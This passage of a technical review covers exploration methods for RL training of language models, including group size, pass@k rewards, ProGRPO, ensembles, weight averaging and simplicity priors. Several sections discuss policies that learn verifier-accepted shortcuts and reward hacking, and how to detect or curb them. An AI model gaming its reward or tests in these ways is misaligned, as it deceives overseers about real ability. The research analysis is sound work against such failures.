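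On the hard set, groups of 512 gave lower average accuracy than smaller groups. Many of the hard problems yielded no success at any group size that the compute budget allowed. Smaller groups left room for more updates on the problems where the model had begun to succeed.

The best group size also depends on the goal. Cheng and colleagues measured how many problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, which reflects how many it can solve at all, and how many it solved all four times, which reflects reliability. Larger groups mainly improved the first measure on hard problems and the second on easy ones. The two goals conflicted most clearly on problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. There, larger groups raised the number of problems solved at least once, but groups of 64 produced the most reliable model. A developer who wants to avoid losing solutions should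 therefore choose larger groups than one who wants high average accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that with a single problem and no shared weights, more updates would be a better use of compute than larger groups. Large groups still do better at high budgets, which they attribute to *interference*, in which an update that helps on one problem harms another. Even on the easy set, where the base model had solved every problem at least 30% of the time, some problems ended training with a success rate near zero. At equal compute, groups of 128 left success rates more even across problems than groups of eight did. This form of lost ability, which the bandit model can't represent, is a second reason to use large groups, besides finding rare solutions.

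On the easy set, varying the number of prompts per update changed the validation reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the group size. On the hard set, the two had about the same effect. Training only on hard problems made the model much worse at easy ones, and adding easy problems largely prevented this.

Theory doesn't settle how to split compute between prompts and rollouts per prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for training on human preferences that strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt when all rollouts take the same compute. If processing a new prompt takes much more compute than generating another answer, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between them, so an eightfold increase in the ratio calls for four times as many rollouts. The bound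 is conservative because it doesn't separate variation between prompts from variation between answers to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues also found that more prompts helped most in short runs on easy problems, but longer runs favoured more rollouts per prompt.

### Rewarding success in any of several attempts

All these methods sample more, or sample elsewhere, without changing the reward. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward by scoring sets of k rollouts instead of single ones. A set earns 1 if any rollout in it is correct and 0 otherwise. The trainer computes an advantage for each set in the usual way and passes it on to the rollouts in that set.

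If w of n rollouts are wrong, the average reward over all sets of k rollouts is the usual pass@k estimate, 1 − C(w, k) / C(n, k).

With four rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and the three that contain the correct rollout succeed. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so successful pairs have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Each rollout's advantage is the average over the pairs that include it. The correct rollout belongs only to successful pairs, so it gets +1. Each wrong rollout belongs to one successful pair and two unsuccessful ones, so it gets −0.33.

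| Correct rollouts out of 4 | Ordinary advantage, correct / wrong | Pass@2 advantage, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.00 / −0.33 |
| 2 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.45 / −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

If three of the four rollouts are correct, every pair contains at least one correct rollout, so training on that prompt stops. With the ordinary reward, training would continue until all four were correct.

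Training on pass@k shifts effort from prompts that are mostly solved to those that are rarely solved, but it does not favour one correct method over another on the same prompt. If single attempts succeed with probability p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 when p is 0.05 and 0.06 when p is 0.5. This scales the step without changing its direction. In a bandit with two equally good options, the policy would therefore follow the same path towards the more likely one, but slow down sooner.

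Pass@k rewards variety when different prompts need different methods and the model can't predict which method a prompt needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of prompts and method B solves the other 40%. Under the ordinary reward, the best policy always uses A and scores 60%. If the policy instead picks A or B with equal probability on each attempt, its pass@1 drops to 50%, but its pass@8 rises from 60% to 99.6%.

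Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training improved single-answer accuracy (pass@1) at first and then stalled, with pass@k almost flat. Pass@k training kept raising pass@k without lowering pass@1. The number of rollouts they needed depended on how they formed the sets. The simplest version puts each rollout in only one set. Reusing rollouts in several randomly drawn sets gave similar pass@k with 32 rollouts to what the simplest version gave with 128. The formula above averages over every possible set, which removes the randomness of the draw. The researchers also report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained first with pass@k and then with the ordinary reward did better on logic puzzles than one trained with the ordinary reward throughout. If the lock-in hypothesis is right, training should follow this order, with exploration first.

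### Favouring the less likely correct answers

To protect one correct method from another, the trainer has to treat correct rollouts unequally. ProGRPO, which Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, introduced, adjusts each rollout's advantage A to

A + α × (c_prompt − c_answer)

Here c_answer is the typical probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, counting only the 20% or so where it was least certain, and c_prompt is the same measure for the prompt. With α = 0.5 and c_prompt = 0.5, a correct answer's advantage would change from 1 to 0.85 if c_answer was 0.8, and to 1.10 if c_answer was 0.3. Training therefore reinforces the less likely answer more strongly, which counteracts its lower probability.

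ProGRPO used eight rollouts per prompt, the same number as the GRPO run it was compared with, and produced much larger gains than other studies got from changing the group size.

| Model | Measure | Base model | GRPO | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 23.6% | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@32 | 57.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@1 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@32 | 62.9% | 63.1% | 72.2% |

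These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. For the smaller model, GRPO reduced pass@32 below the base model's level, and ProGRPO raised it by more than 11 points. If independent groups can reproduce this, it would be good evidence that the update rule causes much of the lost coverage. But the benefit varies. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger one, ProGRPO raised pass@32 only from 76.1% to 78.3%. It also slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on one benchmark, Minerva.

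*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DMPO, which gives each rollout in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the rollout's reward and α sets how strongly reward counts. In a group of four with two correct answers and α = 1, each correct answer has a target share of 37% and each wrong one 13%. Two equally rewarded answers have equal targets, however likely each was at the start. DMPO adds a penalty for the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative preferences, adjusted for length.

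The researchers tested DMPO on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are good. Measured solution quality was 43.9% with DMPO, up from 40.1% with GRPO, and mathematics scores improved by 2.0%. Both methods can protect only approaches that appear in a group, because an approach that none of the eight rollouts used has no advantage to adjust and no share to target.

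### Paying for novelty

A common form of the classical exploration bonus is β/√m, where m is the number of times the behaviour has occurred and β sets the size of the bonus. For a language model, the trainer has to decide what counts as a behaviour. It could count final answers, compare the network's internal activations between rollouts, or subtract reward from rollouts that repeat an earlier mistake.

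Bonuses and repetition penalties can both provide a training signal when every rollout in a group fails. Suppose all eight rollouts for 17 × 24 are wrong, with seven giving 398 and one giving 418. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this group. If 398 has come up 100 times before and 418 never has, a bonus with β = 0.5 adds about 0.05 to the reward for each 398 and 0.5 to the reward for 418. The update then moves probability away from 398.

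It also moves probability towards 418, which is just as wrong. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the new answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. Making the bonus a hundred times smaller wouldn't change this, since the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Li and colleagues designed ProGRPO to adjust the advantage instead of the reward for a related reason. When all the rewards in a group are equal, changing them directly can distort the update.

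An exploration bonus can reward new answers, but most mathematics problems have only one right answer, so once the model has found it, every new answer is wrong. On AIME problems, such a bonus could encourage lucky guesses. It also can't distinguish two methods that give the same answer. Comparing the model's internal activations might distinguish them, but activations also differ when the model changes its wording or switches from English to Chinese.

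Li, Li and colleagues object that exploration bonuses in general can draw a model toward irrelevant novelty. This objection applies less to pass@k training and ProGRPO, which add no separate reward for being different. ProGRPO softens the penalty on an unlikely wrong answer, but that answer has to come up again and succeed before it can gain much.

### Hints and outside guidance

When the model almost never solves a problem, the trainer can give it a hint consisting of the first steps of a known solution. The model continues from there, and the verifier scores the result.

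Supplying the first steps of a solution takes far fewer rollouts than extra sampling. Suppose a solution has three steps and the policy gets each right 1% of the time, so it completes all three once in a million attempts. With the first two steps supplied, the probability of success is 1%, and 64 rollouts have a 47% chance of finding the solution. If training then raises the success rate on the last step to 50%, the trainer can stop supplying the second step. The probability of success is now 0.5%, and 512 rollouts have a 92% chance of finding the solution. Each stage takes a few hundred rollouts, whereas sampling without supplied steps would take hundreds of thousands.

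In the Countdown experiments, supplying an opening as a hint raised the late model's completion rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. In groups of eight, this would raise the chance of at least one success from about 14% to 85%. But if the trainer treats the hint as part of the prompt, the update strengthens only what the model wrote after it, and the late model had mainly lost the ability to write the opening. To learn the opening, the model has to imitate the hint as well, or the trainer has to shorten the hint until the model produces every step itself.

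Guidance can also come from another model. Before NVIDIA began reward training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Up RL* had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it could sample long, coherent solutions from the first update. Its later gains show what prolonged training can do after such a start, but they are weak evidence of what it could do without one.

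Imitating a stronger model doesn't fully solve the problem. In the chess study described earlier, examples of a stronger model's reasoning did not raise the level at which training stalled. A teacher that supplies only one solution per problem can also narrow the range of solutions the student produces, even before reward training begins.

A trainer could instead add a teacher's correct solution to a group where every rollout has failed, so that the group provides a learning signal. But the policy didn't write that solution. The standard correction for samples from another source multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the policy's probability to the teacher's. This shrinks the update most for the tokens the policy least expects, which are the ones it most needs to learn. Leaving out the correction avoids this problem but makes the update a form of imitation. A fair comparison at equal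 compute should also count the resources used to run the teacher or write the hints.

### When exploration finds a shortcut

Exploring with larger groups raises the chance of finding any rare response the verifier accepts, whether it is a general solution or an exploit. If a shortcut has a probability of 0.1% per sample, a group of eight contains it 0.8% of the time and a group of 512 contains it 40% of the time.

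Changing the reward can make this worse. Pass@k training puts more weight on prompts with few successes, and Helff and colleagues found shortcuts most often on hard puzzles. ProGRPO reinforces accepted answers more strongly when the model's confidence in them is low. In the example above, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 got 0.85, and an exploit with a confidence of 0.3 would get 1.10. A novelty bonus is also a hand-crafted reward, and Pan and colleagues warn that hand-crafted rewards and aggressive optimisation can shape a policy in unintended ways.

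Longer training carries the same risk. In Helff and colleagues' controlled run, the model began using the shortcut only after about 250 updates of real improvement. NVIDIA's long run had a milder problem in its third stage, when the model began repeating answers and failing to end them. The team added a penalty for this before continuing.

None of the studies of group size or rollout allocation described here measured how often extra exploration uncovered shortcuts. Most used mathematics problems with known answers, where a verifier rarely misgrades an answer but can't detect one that was guessed or memorised. The gains they report may not carry over to programming tasks with incomplete tests, where exploits are easier to find.

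Some of the exploration budget should therefore go to rechecking rules on renamed objects. Each check takes far less computation than another rollout, and in Helff and colleagues' experiment this kept the shortcut from taking hold.

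## Whether ensembles help

Larger groups and longer runs put all the compute into one policy. A developer could instead train an ensemble, a set of policies whose outputs or weights are compared or combined. The members may find different solutions, so that at least one learns the general method. Their disagreements can show where training has left the answer uncertain. A vote or an average can cancel out mistakes that only a few members make.

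### What independence would buy

Suppose each training run has a 90% chance of locking onto a shortcut. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them lock on is 0.9ⁿ. If they always fail together, that chance stays at 90% however many runs are added. The middle column of the table assumes a partly shared cause, where the base model makes the shortcut certain on 80% of tasks and each run has a 50% chance of locking on in the rest.

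| Number of runs | All lock on, if independent | All lock on, with a partly shared cause | All lock on, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 90% |

Runs that start from one base model are far from independent. They begin with the same probabilities for the shortcut and the general solution, and they usually train on the same prompts with the same verifier. In the bandit model with exact gradients, they would all follow the same path. Actual runs differ only because of random sampling or the order of the prompts.

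Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that chance differences between training runs produced very little variety in behaviour. They trained sets of five *adapters* independently on mathematics. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. They measured how often each adapter used code, checked its own work, wrote in mathematical notation and formatted its answers with headings or lists. On a scale where five would mean five distinct behaviours, the sets scored 1.04 for one base model and 1.03 for another. These scores measure style, so they could miss differences in method.

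Even if one member of an ensemble learns the general solution, someone has to identify it, and the reward can't be used for this when the shortcut and the general solution score alike. A majority vote can be less accurate than a single run. If each of five independent runs has a 10% chance of learning the general solution, there is a 41% chance that at least one learns it, but only a 0.9% chance that three or more do. If the members with the shortcut all give the same wrong answer on a new problem, the vote is right less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run.

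Disagreement among the members is more useful here. In those 41% of cases, a suitable test problem would get different answers from the members, and a person could check which is right, but in the other 59% all five would agree on the wrong answer.

### Bootstrapped exploration

Researchers used ensembles for exploration well before RLVR. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) builds on DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the value of each possible action. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains, the bootstrapped version gives the network several output heads. Each head starts with different random weights and learns from its own random selection of the shared experience. The agent picks one head at random and follows it for a whole episode.

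An agent that follows one head of the ensemble for a whole episode explores more consistently than one that occasionally picks a random action. Random choices almost never produce a particular long sequence of actions, but an agent following a head that overestimates a route's value will take that route to the end. Osband and colleagues report faster learning and better cumulative performance on most Atari games.

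Later work found that training in an ensemble can make the individual members worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten agents on 55 Atari games. Each member generated a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most games, the members did worse on their own than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. A majority vote among the members often made up the difference. So where the ensemble beat the single agent, most of the benefit came from voting, not from better exploration.

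To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches of data. One agent had generated 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, by about as much as the ensemble members had. Agents evidently learn poorly from experience that comes mostly from other agents. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. The ensemble members still outperformed the agent that had generated 10% of the data, which suggests that more varied data helped.

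*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) adapts bootstrapped exploration to language models. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble generates each rollout, and every member trains on it with a random whole-number weight. The weight is zero about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time and higher otherwise, so members form different estimates of which answers earn reward. The members share nearly all their parameters and differ only in small adapters on the final layer, so an ensemble of 16 adds only 7.7% to running time and 16.8% to memory use.

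Menet and colleagues report better training than with GRPO on mathematics and programming, especially with small datasets or reused rollouts. In a test on molecular design, the members' disagreement about a molecule's reward closely tracked their error, which supports using disagreement to detect uncertainty. But members that share so many weights probably share many shortcuts too, and reweighting rollouts can't reinforce a method that no member has sampled.

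### Training members to disagree

If independently trained members are too similar, the trainer can reward them for differing. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can score perfectly on the training data by recognising either the animal or the background. An ordinary ensemble doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because every member tends to learn the simpler feature.

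DivDis trains a network with several heads. Each must label the training data correctly, but their predictions on a separate, unlabelled set must be as close as possible to statistically independent. Training therefore minimises the *mutual information* between heads, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction reduces uncertainty about another's. If two heads each predict "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree or always disagree, because each prediction then determines the other. Heads that always disagree could be using the same feature with the labels reversed. Mutual information falls to zero when the two heads agree half the time, as an animal classifier and a background classifier would if the unlabelled photographs mixed animals and backgrounds evenly.

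A person then labels a few of the photographs the heads most disagree on, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head that gets them right. In tests where a shortcut fitted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four of these labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

This is the case in which reward doesn't distinguish between members. If a model has memorised 17 × 24, the unlabelled set could contain multiplication problems with other numbers, and checking one answer could show which member has only memorised the product. However, Lee and colleagues worked with classifiers that choose from a few labels. Language models can give many different wrong answers, so the members of an ensemble could disagree without any of them learning another method. The trainer also needs unlabelled problems on which the shortcut and the general solution give different answers.

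Hedayatian and colleagues used a related idea for policies trained by reward. Let fₙ be a policy's average reward and bₙ a list of numbers describing its behaviour. Their starting point is to maximise

Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where the second sum covers every pair of policies and ℓ sets how far apart two behaviours must be to count as different. Two identical policies with a reward of 1 incur a penalty of 1, so together they are worth no more than one of them. At a distance of ℓ the penalty is 0.37, and at 2ℓ it is 0.02. The practical algorithm, RePPO, keeps the ordinary reward at full strength and adds a limited push away from similar policies.

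On the Atari game Seaquest, independently trained policies all settled on the same inferior strategy, while RePPO found a better one. The researchers trained eight independent policies in each of five repeats, and all 40 patrolled near the sea floor. If each had had an independent 10% chance of doing something else, there would have been a 98.5% chance that at least one did. RePPO pushed some policies towards shallower water, and in four of the five repeats its best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independent one. RePPO worked here because the researchers had chosen to measure the agent's position.

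The results for language models were much weaker. RePPO raised the effective number of styles among five adapters from 1.04 to 1.85 on one model and from 1.03 to 2.57 on another, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. One adapter appended Python code to its solutions and another wrote itemised lists. As a group, the five RePPO adapters solved no more problems than the independently trained adapters. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation rather than strategy.

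### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also use an ensemble to supply the reward. A policy can exploit the mistakes of a reward model trained to imitate human judgements, but several reward models may not all make the same mistake. Suppose five of them score an answer 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0. The mean is 1.36, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score, −1.0, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 0.18.

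*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that cautious rules of this kind almost always helped. The rules prevented the reward from rising at the expense of quality when the system only picked the best of several sampled answers. In PPO training, they reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members' shared origins matter. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers selected to score highly, and they disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs than from the same one. On two of the tasks, two models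 from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs gave better results than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and both beat a single reward model. But neither eliminated reward hacking. Policies still wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality, because all the reward models made similar mistakes. This is direct evidence that fine-tuned copies of one model share errors, and that separate pretraining only partly removes them.

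Later work reduced the computing resources these ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one model with three output heads gave similar results to three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which separate adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate heads.

In RLVR, identical copies of a verifier would always give the same result, so a second verifier helps only if it applies a different test, such as the train puzzles with changed names.

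### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Another approach combines several versions of the same model. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics solutions. As training continued, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The researchers then averaged each weight in a late checkpoint with the same weight in an early one:

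averaged weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. It was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either checkpoint. Averaging takes almost no extra compute, since the checkpoints come from one run and the result is a single model. In the Countdown experiments, blending early weights into the late layers of a reward-trained model also restored some lost solutions.

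Dang and colleagues also prove that in a bandit with several equally good options, GRPO without a KL penalty ends up choosing only one of them. With the penalty, a simpler policy-gradient method keeps the good options in their original proportions, so two that start at 20% and 10% finish at a ratio of two to one. The penalty can preserve variety but not increase it, so a varied starting model matters. Similarly, averaging can bring back an approach that an early checkpoint used, but it is unlikely to supply one that no checkpoint had.

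### Splitting an RLVR budget

Adapters make it practical to train many policies, because one base model of tens of gigabytes can serve any number of adapters of tens of megabytes each (*PopuLoRA*, 2026). Training compute matters more than storage. Five full runs use five times as many rollouts as one, so a fair comparison gives a single model the same total number of rollouts.

In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) compared a single adapter with ensembles of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They trained the single adapter with GRPO on 2,000 problems, using about 16,000 rollouts, and divided the same problems and rollouts among the adapters in each ensemble. At test time, each method produced 160 answers per problem and returned the most common one. The table shows the accuracy of this vote on five sets of mathematics and logic problems, averaged over three repeats. The adapter that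 stopped early had about as many updates as each adapter in the ensemble of 16.

| Model | Before RLVR | One adapter, full budget | One adapter, stopped early | 16 adapters, budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.3% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

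Training one adapter on the full budget improved its single answers on every model, by 9.7 percentage points on Llama, but made the vote worse on three of the four. The answers had become more likely to be wrong on the same problems. On Llama, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46 during training. Averaging K sources whose errors have correlation ρ reduces noise about as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 16 sources, that is 3.1 at the lower correlation and 2.0 at the higher one. (Some of the correlation arises simply because some problems are harder than others.)

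Splitting the budget across several adapters gave a better vote than fully training a single adapter in all 16 combinations of model and number of adapters. Stopping the single adapter early recovered much of this benefit. The split adapters beat the early-stopped one in ten of the 16 and tied in one. Their advantage was clearest with 8 or 16 adapters, which kept more of the improvement in single answers.

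The evidence that splitting finds new solutions is weak. The adapters together solved more problems at least once in 160 attempts than the fully trained adapter did, but in 23 of 32 comparisons they solved slightly fewer than the model had before training. Splitting therefore mostly limited how many solvable problems were lost in training. Training each adapter on a different branch of mathematics made their errors no less correlated than training them on random problems.

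In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight policies in parallel and periodically gave them a validation test. If a policy in the bottom quarter trailed the best by a set margin, they altered its training settings. If it trailed by more, they replaced its weights with those of a stronger policy. On four benchmarks, this gave better average results than eight independent runs with the same total compute. When training started with poor settings, the population kept improving while the independent runs lost their early gains.

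Copying can rescue a failed run, but it also makes the population less varied. Xu and colleagues use stricter rules for copying than earlier population methods, partly to preserve variety. Copying could also spread a shortcut that passes the validation test. If each of eight runs has an independent 10% chance of finding an exploit that outscores honest work, there is a 57% chance that at least one finds it, and the others may then copy its weights.

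Policies from different base models should have less in common than policies from the same one. *More Than One Teacher* (2025) uses outside guidance from several models instead of a single teacher, and only when successes are scarce.

### An ensemble or larger groups

The obvious alternative to an ensemble is one run with larger groups. Five runs with eight rollouts per prompt together use as many rollouts per update as one run with 40. If a shortcut takes over after about 20 updates, both plans sample the prompt about 800 times before then, so they have roughly the same chance of finding a rare general solution.

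In separate runs, a general solution that gets ahead in one policy is safe from the shortcuts in the other four, but those four learn nothing from it. In the single run, every success trains the same policy, but the larger groups make the outcome depend less on chance. If the shortcut is the likely outcome, an ensemble relies on chance for the general solution to get ahead in at least one policy.

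The existing comparisons don't show which plan is better. Williams and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt for both the single adapter and the split adapters, so they did not test larger groups. Xu and colleagues compared their population with independent runs, not with one run given the compute of all eight. Outside RLVR, *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that eight jointly trained adapters scored about two percentage points higher on commonsense reasoning than eight adapters merged into one. However, the joint training used eight times the compute.

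No published study appears to have compared an ensemble with a single RLVR run at equal compute and counted how many of the resulting policies relied on a shortcut. The train puzzles would suit such a test. A researcher could train five policies with small groups and one with groups five times as large, all with the ordinary verifier, then use renamed puzzles to count the policies that had learned real rules.

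## Whether a preference for simple solutions helps

An ensemble may contain the general solution, but someone still has to identify it. A preference for simple solutions would select it automatically if it were the simplest one that earns the reward. The general solution is plausibly simpler than memorisation, because a list of answers grows with every training case and a rule does not. It is less plausible that the general solution is simpler than a shortcut, because many shortcuts are simpler than the real task.

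A *simplicity prior* is a preference, before seeing the data, for solutions with a short description. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this idea exact by giving every computer program that reproduces the data a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can calculate these weights in full, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file. Weight decay is a rougher substitute that penalizes large network parameters rather than long descriptions.

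### A worked example

If storing the answer to one training case takes 10 bits, a lookup table for n cases takes 10n bits. A general rule that takes 2,000 bits regardless of the number of cases would be shorter than the table only above 200 cases. At 300 cases the rule is 1,000 bits shorter, so Solomonoff's weighting gives it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the table.

A shortcut could also take 50 bits and give the right answer in half the cases. To fit the data, it would need a 10-bit correction for each of the other cases, for a total of 50 + 5n bits. The general rule is now the shortest description only when there are more than 390 cases. But if the verifier accepts all of the shortcut's answers, the shortcut needs no corrections and its description stays at 50 bits.

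| Training cases | Lookup table | Shortcut plus corrections | General rule | Shortcut, if the verifier always accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 550 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |
| 300 | 3,000 bits | 1,550 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |
| 500 | 5,000 bits | 2,550 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |
| 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 50,050 bits | 2,000 bits | 50 bits |

With more data, the general rule becomes simpler than the lookup table and eventually simpler than a shortcut that the verifier sometimes rejects. But a shortcut that the verifier always accepts stays 1,950 bits shorter than the general rule however much data there is. A shortcut that fails only occasionally also keeps its advantage for a long time. If the 50-bit shortcut is wrong in 1% of cases, its corrections add only a tenth of a bit per case on average, so the general rule becomes shorter only beyond 19,500 cases.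 A developer who relies on a preference for simplicity therefore needs training cases on which the shortcut fails.

The result also depends on whether the developer favours simple answers or simple policies. In the train puzzles, a rule such as "has a red car" is shorter than a list of ten trains, so penalising the length of the written answer might favour real rules. But a preference for simple policies would favour the list, because "copy out the names of the eastbound trains" is a very short procedure that works on every puzzle.

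### The built-in preference of neural networks

Neural networks tend towards simple functions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that turn seven binary inputs into a single 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The researchers estimated a function's complexity from how far a standard compression method could shorten its string. They then gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

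Earlier researchers had found the same tendency towards simple functions but couldn't change it much, so they couldn't rule out that some other property of networks caused good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues found a type of network in which drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the tendency. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker tendency on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training answers, and picking one at random did no better than chance. The networks with the stronger tendency made far fewer errors than the others when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

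Even the weaker tendency made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average one. This wasn't enough because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of available functions, so complex functions dominate unless each extra bit also halves the probability of each function. The networks with the narrower range of weights came close to this balance and gave about the same total probability to every level of complexity.

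This is good evidence that a simplicity prior helps networks generalise, at least on tiny tasks with simple answers. However, the function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, which matters for shortcuts. It fitted all the training cases but left out part of the real rule.

Mingard and colleagues' measurements used random weights, and gradient descent might find different functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint of the same study, cites a comparison across many datasets. Trained networks reached particular functions about as often as random sampling would among functions that fit the data. This may not extend to harder tasks if gradient descent learns whatever is easiest next, as *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* hypothesizes.

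### When the simplest solution is a shortcut

Harshay Shah and colleagues described the harm early in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one experiment, each image combined an easy handwritten digit with a harder photograph, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied on the digit alone. Scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs did not affect it. A network did learn both features in the digit-and-pattern experiment described earlier, but the researchers had made those features about equally hard to learn.

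*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, contrary to Occam's razor. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, it probably has no trivial solution, so a simple model that appears to solve it has probably found a shortcut. The paper's example is the perceptron, a one-layer network that people once expected to master computer vision. The paper proposes training a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts. If that network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

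A developer could apply the same idea to RLVR by training a much smaller model on the same prompts and inspecting the prompts it learns to solve. Some of these would be easy without having a shortcut. The method would also miss shortcuts that are beyond the smaller model's ability. In the train puzzles, some capable models took the shortcut while several weaker ones never did.

Wen and colleagues tested the belief that simpler solutions generalise better on large language models. Their pretraining checkpoints suit the purpose because some follow shallow patterns and others do the real task. One of their measures of complexity was *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions the network's activations use when it processes different inputs. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, then

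effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is 10 when activations are spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when they vary along only one. The researchers compared effective rank and four similar measures with each checkpoint's probability of answering correctly, on 14 datasets. For each measure, they kept the layer with the strongest correlation.

The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but choosing the best of many layers inflates these figures, and a random measure reached 0.4 in the same way. The correlations were also inconsistent. Some reached 0.7 to 0.9 on one dataset and disappeared on another, and a measure's correlation could be strongly positive in one layer and strongly negative in the next. Checkpoints that generalised well had high effective rank in some cases and low in others.

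In May 2026, Wen and colleagues presented these results as "falsifying the monolithic belief" that simpler solutions generalise better. In their September version, they moved the test to an appendix and wrote only that the picture is more nuanced. The later wording fits the evidence better, because effective rank is a weak proxy for description length, and a measure that barely beats a random one can't confirm or refute that belief. The results do show that developers can't currently use these measures to identify the checkpoint that has learned the general solution.

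Another study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, found that a fall in effective rank can accompany either better generalisation or lower variety. During the pretraining of two model families, effective rank rose two- to threefold after a brief initial collapse, while the models learned short word sequences from the training text. It then fell while they improved at questions that require longer context. It fell again during RLVR, but this time the models' outputs became less varied.

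### The base model as the prior

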